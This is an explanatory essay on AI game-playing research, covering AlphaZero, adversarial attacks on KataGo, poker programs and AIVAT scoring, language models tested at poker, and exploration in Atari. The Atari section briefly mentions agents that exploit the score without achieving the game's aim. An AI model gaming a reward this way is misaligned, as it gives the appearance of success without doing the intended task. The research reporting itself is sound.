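Self-play also avoids the problem with the toy robot arm, which needed about a million random attempts to get its first reward. Every game of Go has a winner, because White's bonus includes a half point that rules out ties, so even the first game between two random players produces a useful result. Unlike a robot putting away a cup, the program has an opponent that starts out equally unskilled and improves along with it, so winning never becomes too hard or too easy.

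After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then applied almost the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each game with the same network design and nearly identical settings. They used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

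| Program | Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Beat the program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Beat the program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |
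| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

### What held Go back

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after about four hours of training, Elmo at shogi after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. Machine victories over human champions in chess and Go had come nineteen years apart, but AlphaZero's training times for the two games differed by only a few hours. The targets weren't equally hard, since Stockfish was far stronger than any human and that version of AlphaGo had lost a game to Lee. The rules for deciding the winner hadn't changed, so the nineteen-year gap must have had other causes.

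A shortage of human data seems unlikely to be the main reason Go took longer. DeepMind trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, on human games. It was stronger at first and always better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero. Human games may still have helped DeepMind reach its 2016 victory sooner, since the version that won had learned from them.

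Even in a simulator, a practice game of Go takes more computing than one of chess. AlphaZero generated 44 million chess games in 9 hours but only 21 million Go games in 34, so each Go game took about eight times as much computing. If the computing power available for a given sum doubles every two years, that difference accounts for about six years of the nineteen-year gap.

New methods also had a large effect. DeepMind's researchers trained networks of different designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network, originally developed for image recognition, raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Because the training games and their results were the same for every network, neither better checking nor extra practice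 could have caused the improvement.

These methods would have been impractical in 1997. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network needs roughly 17 billion arithmetic operations to judge one position, and the fastest computer of 1997, ASCI Red, performed about 1.3 trillion operations a second. On that machine, a search of 1,600 positions would have taken about 21 seconds, a 200-move game about 70 minutes, and the 4.9 million training games about 650 years. Later programs learned more efficiently, but even with a hundredfold saving, training would have taken more than six years.

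Playing would have taken far less computation than training. The larger network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui. If someone had been able to supply the trained network, ASCI Red could have computed such a move in a few hundredths of a second.

Hardware is a weaker explanation for the late arrival of Monte Carlo tree search. Crazy Stone ran on one ordinary PC in 2006, and a 1997 supercomputer could have run it too, so this part of the delay seems to have happened mostly because no one had yet thought of the method.

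Chess came first because people could write a tolerable evaluation function by hand and 1997 chips could compute it quickly. In Go, a comparable function had to be learned, which took better neural networks and far more computing power. Verifier's law doesn't explain this order. But once those networks and that computing power were available, checking who won each game was enough to train a Go program without human examples. This supports the law's more modest claim that AI can be trained on tasks whose results can be checked.

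### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo Zero's training tested whether the program could beat versions of itself. A program that passes this test and beats every human champion can still lose to opponents that play badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit this opponent instead of learning to play Go well.

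The first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early. The adversary left stray stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would have agreed that these were dead, but Tromp-Taylor scoring doesn't remove dead stones, so KataGo got no points for the area. The adversary won on a technicality, although KataGo had trained under the same scoring rule.

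The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attack still won 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, a search that can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

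Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, so KataGo's strength against other opponents is a poor guide to how it will fare against this one. The trick doesn't require a computer's precision. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other programs have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that another team won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move.

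KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. The search sizes in the table are the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

| Defence | Success against known attacks | Success of newly trained attacks |
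|---|---|---|
| Start some training games from cyclic positions | The original adversary won none of 50 games | A new cyclic attack won 65% (4,096 positions); a different kind of attack won 91% (512 positions) |
| Train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds | The defender learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time | A new attack won 81% (512 positions); the last attacker in the series won 42% (65,536 positions) |
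| Replace the type of neural network | Not applicable | Cyclic attacks still worked |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply. However, the attack that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same cycle. A person who understood the original trick could deal with them easily, but the networks had to learn each variation almost separately.

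Because changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the program's blind spots. An opponent that chooses moves exactly as the program does may never create the positions that would expose them. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits Tesauro's observation that self-play can stop improving a program when both sides make the same mistake.

The outcome check gave the correct winner of every training game, so it wasn't the problem. But a program's wins against copies of itself are a biased measure of its skill against opponents in general. Playing more games averages out noise, as it did in backgammon, but does much less to correct a bias when the opponents are all of the same kind.

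A better measure would be exploitability, the average amount a strategy would lose to the best possible counter-strategy. Researchers can compute it exactly for some small games, but Go is far too large, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on a program's exploitability.

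## Poker and the problem of luck, 2003–2019

It is easy to check who won a poker hand but hard to tell who played it better. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card combination wins the pot.

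Researchers concentrated on the two-player game, which has two main versions. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

### How many hands it takes

Players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a sizable win rate. That averages only 0.05 big blinds a hand, and a player can win or lose dozens in a single hand.

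If σ is the standard deviation of one hand, the average over n hands has a standard error of σ/√n. By convention, an edge counts as established when it is about two standard errors away from zero, so

n ≈ (2σ/edge)².

If σ is 20 big blinds and the edge is 0.05, n is (40/0.05)², or 640,000 hands. At 200 hands an hour for 12 hours every day, playing them would take almost nine months. Even then, a player with exactly this edge would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true edge as above it.

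The real σ depends on the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts it at about 5 big blinds for limit poker. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports about 13 in simulated no-limit games in which each player started with 100 big blinds. The margin of error that Moravčík and colleagues give for their match, in which each player started with 200 big blinds, implies about 24.

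| Two-player game | σ in big blinds | Hands needed for an edge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 5 | 40,000 |
| No-limit, 100 big blinds each | 13 | 270,000 |
| No-limit, 200 big blinds each | 24 | 920,000 |

### A check without luck

In the smaller forms of poker, unlike in Go, a computer can calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is its average loss to the best possible counter-strategy. A complete strategy specifies how often to fold, call or raise in every situation. Given those probabilities, the computer goes through every deal and every sequence of bets and finds the opponent's best reply at each point. The calculation needs no actual opponents, and luck doesn't affect the result because each deal is weighted by its probability.

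Judging players by money won and by exploitability can give very different results. In rock-paper-scissors, a match between a player who chooses at random and one who always plays rock will end roughly level, however long it lasts. But anyone who noticed the second player's habit could win every round.

A strategy with zero exploitability is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains that in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who uses such a strategy and takes both positions at the table equally often can't lose on average to anyone. A program can therefore aim for an equilibrium without knowing anything about its future opponents.

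### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The tree search that worked for chess doesn't carry over to poker because poker, like StarCraft II and Dota 2, hides information from the players. The best move in chess depends only on the position, while in poker it depends on what the opponent might be holding. The opponent's bets offer clues, but how to read them depends on the opponent's strategy, which depends on the program's own. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that even the value of an action depends on how often a player takes it, since a bluff earns money only if the player doesn't bluff all the time.

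Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, deals with this by adjusting the whole strategy through self-play. Researchers introduced it in 2007. At each decision the program keeps a running total for every action, called its regret, which records how much better that action would have done than the program's current mix of actions. After each round of training it updates the total:

R(a) ← R(a) + w × [v(a) − v̄].

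Here v(a) is the average result of taking action a, v̄ is the average result of the current mix, and w is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision. In the next round, the program takes each action in proportion to its regret and drops any action whose regret is negative. If no regret is positive, it chooses at random.

Kuhn poker, a toy game with only a jack, a queen and a king, is small enough to follow by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Suppose the program holds the queen and the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two against the jack and loses two against the king.

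| Round | Opponent bets with | Chance that the program calls | Value of calling | Value of folding | Regret for calling afterwards | Regret for folding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half its jacks, half its kings | 50% | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | all its kings, no jacks | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | | 50% | | | | |

In round 1 the program's mix earns −0.5 on average. Calling would have done 0.5 better and folding 0.5 worse, so in round 2 the program always calls. By then the opponent has stopped bluffing, and folding would have saved a chip. The two regrets are now equal, and the program goes back to calling half the time. (The weight w is the same in both rounds, so the table leaves it out.)

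The strategy may keep swinging like this, but its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker the program ends up calling with the queen one time in three. If it called less often, the opponent could profit by bluffing with every jack, and if it called more often, those bluffs would lose money and the opponent would stop.

The values in the table are calculated, not taken from winnings in actual hands. A person who folds usually never finds out what a call would have earned, but a program playing itself has access to both strategies and can calculate the value of every option, including those it didn't choose. In large games it has to sample some of the cards and actions, which brings back some noise. The version of CFR behind the program Libratus still calculated what other actions would have earned.

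### Cepheus and what "solved" means

Better methods let researchers solve much larger games. The first competitive program for two-player limit hold'em, in 2003, relied on solutions to simplified versions of the game. In 2005, a related method solved a toy version of poker with 3.9 million decision points. By 2012, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) had solved games with up to 38 billion decision points. Full two-player limit hold'em has 13.8 trillion, even counting equivalent situations only once.

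Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that their program Cepheus had "essentially" solved this game. They used a faster version of CFR on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, and compressed the program's tables from 262 terabytes to under 11.

They defined "essentially solved" by imagining a person who knows the perfect counter-strategy and plays it without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. With σ at 5 big blinds, this person would need an average edge of about

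1.64 × 5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds

a hand to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. A strategy with an exploitability below this threshold counts as essentially solved, since a lifetime of play can't reliably distinguish it from a perfect one. Cepheus met this standard.

This is a stronger result than beating a champion, because it covers every possible opponent. No opponent can expect to gain more than a tenth of a big blind per 100 hands over what perfect play would allow, so there is no equivalent here of the attack on the Go program KataGo.

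### AIVAT

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for anyone to calculate a strategy's exploitability. To show that a no-limit program was good, researchers had to go back to testing it against people.

In 2015 Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals would call that a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues describe its statistical significance as borderline. In an ordinary match, with a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, it would take about 280,000 hands to establish a margin of this size. According to Communications of the ACM, the developers found the defeat convincing enough to scrap Claudico and start again.

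Burch and colleagues then developed AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the score. Suppose the next shared card could be one of three, each equally likely, and a program estimates that they would be worth +10, 0 and −4 chips to it. The average is +2. If the first card comes, the program has been lucky by 8 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 8 from its result. It adds 2 for the second card and 6 for the third. These corrections average zero, so they can't favour either player in the long run. This holds even if the estimates are wrong, though poor estimates remove less of the luck.

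AIVAT makes the same correction for the program's own random choices. If a strategy bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, whether it bluffs on a given hand is also a matter of luck. This step requires the exact probabilities, which a program can provide and a person can't. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards that the program might have held after playing the same way. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones it held.

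In the simulated games with 100 big blinds each, AIVAT reduced σ from 13 to about 4. Establishing an edge of 0.05 would then take about 26,000 hands instead of 270,000.

### Matches against professionals

The table gives results in big blinds per 100 hands from the program's side, with 95% margins of error where the sources allow them.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Won in chips | Won after AIVAT |
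|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 professionals | 80,000 | −9.1 | – |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 49.2 ± 22.0 | 48.6 ± 4.0 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 leading specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 | – |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | −7.0 ± 17.2 | 4.8 ± 4.9 |

Before DeepStack, no-limit programs usually solved a simplified version of the game, a technique called abstraction. They might treat a bet of $101 as a bet of $100, for instance, and play similar hands in the same way. This made the game manageable but left large weaknesses in their play. Moravčík and colleagues describe a test called local best response, which uses a program's strategy to search for profitable replies to it. Each of three leading programs lost at least 330 big blinds per 100 hands to the test, while a player who folds every hand loses only 75. Two of those programs, Slumbot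 and Act1, were almost level when they played each other, yet Slumbot lost 402 to the test and Act1 lost 330.

Moravčík and colleagues' DeepStack works out a new strategy each time it has to act. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what comes after, much as AlphaGo used its value network. But a poker position has no single value, so the network takes as input the probability that each player holds each possible hand, and estimates the value of each hand. The team generated 10 million random situations from late in a hand and solved them approximately with CFR, which took more than 175 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). They trained the network on these solutions, then used it to help solve a million situations from earlier in a hand. The training used neither recorded human games nor the winnings from finished hands.

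AIVAT narrowed the margin of error in DeepStack's match from 22 to 4 big blinds per 100 hands. Without it, that precision would have taken about 1.4 million hands. The correction also reversed Dmitry Lesnoy's result. He won 8.7 big blinds per 100 over 3,000 hands, but the corrected estimate has DeepStack ahead by 41.1 ± 13.8. Eleven players completed all 3,000 hands, and DeepStack's corrected lead was statistically significant against all of them except Martin Sturc.

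The skill of those players is less certain. Their professional status was self-reported, and only the top three won prizes, the largest being 5,000 Canadian dollars. DeepStack's larger margin therefore doesn't mean it was stronger than Libratus, which faced tougher opponents. The local best response test found no weakness in DeepStack and lost at least 35 big blinds per 100 hands to it, but a cleverer attack might do better.

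Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed Libratus at Carnegie Mellon. It played its match over 20 days in January 2017 for a prize pool of $200,000. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, a margin significant at the 99.98% level. The university later reported that Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

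Libratus used CFR to compute a detailed plan for the early betting rounds and a rougher one for the rest. When a hand reached the later rounds, it solved the remaining game again in finer detail, keeping the new solution consistent with the overall plan. If it had ignored the plan, an opponent could have exploited it by playing differently earlier in the hand. Libratus also computed better responses to bets that its professional opponents made but its plan had left out. Their play thus influenced which parts of the strategy it improved, but it found the improvements by calculation. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that all this took more than 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 core-years.

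### Pluribus and the lost guarantee

With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing on average. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 chip. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose at random, and each player then breaks even on average. But if two players always choose heads, a third who chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 chip a round. Those two are also following an equilibrium, one in which everyone always chooses heads.

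The same problem arises in six-player poker, where finding an equilibrium is also harder and low exploitability is a less obvious goal. Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, still learned through CFR and self-play, but it had no comparable guarantee of its strength, so the evidence for it came from play against people.

That evidence is fairly weak. Pluribus lost chips over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, and came out ahead only after the results were adjusted for luck using AIVAT. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents, it would still have had an adjusted score this high about 3% of the time. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, conclude that AIVAT showed Pluribus to be superhuman. The adjusted score is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was winning, but much weaker than the evidence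 for DeepStack or Libratus.

### Poker and verifier's law

Poker counts against the narrow reading of verifier's law. If a clear result were enough, AI should have mastered poker about as early as chess, and it didn't. Luck can't have been the main obstacle to learning, even though the full reading would allow that explanation because low noise is one of Wei's conditions. The program Polaris beat professionals at limit poker in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, a game without any luck. Libratus won at no-limit less than a year after AlphaGo's victory.

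CFR avoided much of the luck by calculating what each action was worth. Where a program had to sample, it could play more hands, as TD-Gammon had played more games. At a thousand hands a second, 640,000 hands take less than 11 minutes. When the opponents were people, the same luck made it expensive to find out who was better.

Poker makes the earlier defence of the law, that the whole policy is what needs verifying, more precise. Exploitability is objective, free of noise and graded, so by that standard limit poker was always a checkable task. The full reading is therefore not contradicted, but it doesn't explain the timing. Researchers could already calculate exploitability in small games when CFR appeared, and CFR added a way to solve much larger ones. Checking also improved shortly before Cepheus, when a faster technique made it practical to calculate exploitability for full limit hold'em,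 which many had thought impossible. But Bowling and colleagues used that technique to confirm how good their strategy was, and CFR doesn't need it for training.

No-limit poker is harder to fit into this defence. DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at the two-player game although nobody could calculate how exploitable the programs were. Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game, where even an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to avoid losing on average. The programs did rely on a different kind of checking, because they could use the rules to compute the value of each action in a simulated game. If this counts as verification, the law is compatible with poker, but its explanation is then almost the same as saying that poker was easy to simulate.

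### Language models at the poker table

Researchers now use AIVAT to test general-purpose language models, which are too slow and expensive to play hundreds of thousands of hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that their company sells as part of a poker training service. The experiment cost about $5,200. Without AIVAT, it would have needed roughly ten times as many hands and cost ten times as much.

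However, the method's corrections are unbiased only if evaluators choose the value estimates without looking at the hands they will score. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated the problem on 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment. When they tuned the estimates to make the scores as consistent as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. They know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, and they recommend setting the estimates in advance.

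Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with unreliable estimates reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with weighting all hands equally, though it can introduce a small bias. Because they didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, they could correct only for luck in the cards. Their standard error of 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands was therefore still three times as large as what Pluribus's developers achieved with full AIVAT.

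Language models have improved quickly at poker but still lose to GTO Wizard AI. Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in April and May 2026. They also gave the models advice from PokerSkill, a library of rules written by expert players.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands (± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
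| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands in the test by Provost and colleagues, about twice what a player would lose by folding every hand. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* also shows no language model beating the program.

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned as if it held a king and a queen when it had a four and a seven.

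These scores probably understate how badly the models could lose. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it doesn't try to exploit predictable play. GPT-5.3 is quite predictable, since it re-raises an opponent's opening raise only with its very best hands, and an observant player would know to fold when it does. Provost and colleagues want to add opponents that adapt to a model's play, which would bring the test closer to measuring exploitability.

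## Atari games whose rewards are hard to find, 2013–2020

Atari 2600 games come close to a controlled experiment on the role of rewards. Since 2012, researchers have run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the console, supports more than 50 games and reads the score automatically. Results are equally easy to check in every game, and an attempt always takes little computation, but the games differ greatly in how often a player scores. In Pong, every rally gives one side a point within seconds, while Pitfall! has 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms.

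Outside developers designed the games to entertain people. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points out that AI researchers therefore couldn't tailor the games to their own methods.

### Deep Q-learning

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced deep Q-learning in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and published fuller results in *Nature* in 2015. Their program, DQN (deep Q-network), received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It used the same design and training procedure for every game, but Plaat notes that a network trained on one game couldn't play another well.

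The network takes the last four screens, s, and outputs a number Q(s, a) for each action a. This number estimates the total reward the program will collect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ (slightly below 1) for each step of delay. Training reduces the squared error

[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²,

where r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is what it sees next, and the maximum is its highest estimate for any next action a′. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the best estimate afterwards is 5, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5, training moves the estimate up towards 5.95. As in TD-Gammon, information about a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it.

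Consecutive screens are so alike that learning from them in order makes training unstable, so DQN stores its experience and learns from random samples of it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without this stored experience. DQN also computes its targets with an older copy of the network, so that they don't shift with every update to the network.

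DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimated future reward but sometimes picks one at random, a method called ε-greedy exploration. The random picks are its only way of trying actions with lower estimates.

DeepMind measured results as

100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so 0 means no better than random play and 100 means as good as a professional games tester. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, DQN beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75 on 29 of them. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero. The update rule helps to explain this. If r is always 0 and the estimates start near 0, the targets stay near 0 too, and the program has no reason to prefer one action to another.

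### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

The player of Montezuma's Revenge guides a small figure through rooms full of traps, 24 of them on each level. The first reward is a key in the starting room. To get it, the figure has to:

1. climb down a ladder;
2. cross to a rope and get down from it;
3. climb down a second ladder;
4. jump over a moving skull;
5. climb a third ladder to the key.

It then has to go back almost to where it started and use the key to open one of two doors.

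A program like DQN chooses among 18 actions every four frames, or 15 times a second. If the route took exactly ten correct choices, a random player would make all ten with a probability of (1/18)¹⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. At 15 choices a second, the first success would take about 75,000 years on average.

The real game needs many more than ten choices, but it is far more forgiving because many different sequences lead to the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, put the rate at about one reward per half million random steps, or roughly nine hours of play. They explain the low rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each of the five stages. If each chance were 1 in 14, for example, the player would get through all five about once in 540,000 tries.

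Nine hours is short for a program that trains on 200 million frames, the equivalent of 39 days of play. But DQN acts mostly at random only near the start of training, when it can expect to find the key once or twice at best. The next rewards are even harder to reach by chance. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a random player leaves the first room only once every few million steps.

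More practice helped a little. Later programs without special exploration methods reliably scored about 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human. But they did not improve further even when trained on up to 22 billion frames, and their Pitfall! scores never rose above zero. Plentiful simulated practice was therefore not enough by itself.

People find the key much sooner because they don't begin at random. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) observe in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* that a person whose character is on a ladder knows to press only up or down, without having to learn this from the game. They also note that Montezuma's Revenge has no penalty for standing still. In Breakout or Pong, doing nothing soon loses points or ends the game, so the program learns something even from a bad start.

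### Which games are hard to explore

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, sorted the games roughly by how hard they are to explore:

| Group | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Occasional random actions are enough to find good play | Boxing, Enduro, Skiing |
| Easy, with a score exploit | Occasional random actions find a way to score highly without achieving the game's aim | Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest, Road Runner |
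| Hard, with frequent rewards | Points come often, but good play needs more deliberate exploration | Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert |
| Hard, with sparse rewards | Random actions rarely earn anything | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

Agents usually scored poorly when rewards were sparse. When Bellemare and colleagues ran DQN for comparison, it matched the average human score on only one of the seven sparse games, Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road. On each of the other six, it scored less than a tenth of the human average.

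The eight games in the score-exploit group show a limit of automatic scoring. The emulator reports points perfectly, but a high score doesn't prove that the program has done what the player is supposed to do. For these games, a benchmark that uses only the score measures performance on a slightly different task from the one people have in mind.

### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to give the program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest way is to count how often each screen has appeared, but there are so many possible screens that nearly all the counts stay at zero. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the bonus is then the same almost everywhere, so it doesn't guide the search.

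Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that takes similar screens into account. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability ρ, based on everything the program has seen so far. After the model has learned from this screen as well, the probability rises to ρ′. The estimated count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If 2 of 10 earlier screens were identical to this one and the model only tracks frequencies, ρ is 2/10, ρ′ is 3/11, and N is exactly 2. If the model also accounts for similarity, screens that are merely alike count partly towards N. The bonus is 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 after 100 visits.

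After 50 million frames, a version of DQN had visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with this bonus, compared with two without it. Its average score with the bonus reached 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. But the benefit depended on the learning algorithm. A different algorithm, A3C, averaged only 143 points on this game with the bonus after 200 million frames.

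Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, measures novelty differently. One neural network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers for the screens the program has visited. Its error is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

Earlier methods had rewarded programs for failing to predict the next screen. A program could collect such rewards forever by watching random static, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues saw a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a common way to stop programs from memorising a fixed sequence. A program with the older type of bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms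 because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the numbers it has to predict depend only on the current screen.

Burda and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with and without their bonus on six of the sparse games:

| Game | Without bonus | With bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
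| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Testing programs with and without the bonus on the same game, scored the same way, gives better evidence than comparing different games, which also differ in their graphics, length and difficulty. The bonus made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, so scarce rewards may not be the main difficulty there. In Pitfall!, many actions lose a few points, and programs often learn to avoid the losses by hardly moving.

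The team also trained programs on the bonus alone, without the score. These programs still explored more than half of the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and in four of five runs their best attempt scored 6,700 points. They didn't reach that score consistently, because they had no reason to keep collecting points once doing so was no longer new. But they learned much of what the game requires without any measure of how well they were playing.

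Novelty helped less with long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. Two doors block the way to the final room, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The program did this only occasionally, and by accident.

### Starting in the middle of the game

Another remedy is to begin practice close to the reward. In the earlier robot arm example, a random policy needed about a million attempts to get a cup into a cupboard in ten moves. If the arm starts one move from the end, it finds the right move in four attempts on average. It can then start two moves from the end, and so on back to the beginning. If it learns each move after a single success, it needs about 40 attempts in total, which would take a physical arm less than seven minutes instead of 121 days. This assumes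 someone can put the arm and the cup in the right position each time.

Salimans and Chen trained a program to play Montezuma's Revenge using a recording of one game. They weren't skilled players, so they made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, and reached 71,500 points. The program first practised from near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts did as well as the recording from that point on, its starting point moved a little earlier. The program had to earn its own points and could depart from the recording. It finished with 74,500 points, partly by picking up diamonds that Salimans and Chen had missed.

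One recording removed most of the search, but training still took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 GPUs. The program's average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated a quarter of its actions. The method failed on Gravitar and Pitfall!, possibly because their screens are harder to interpret.

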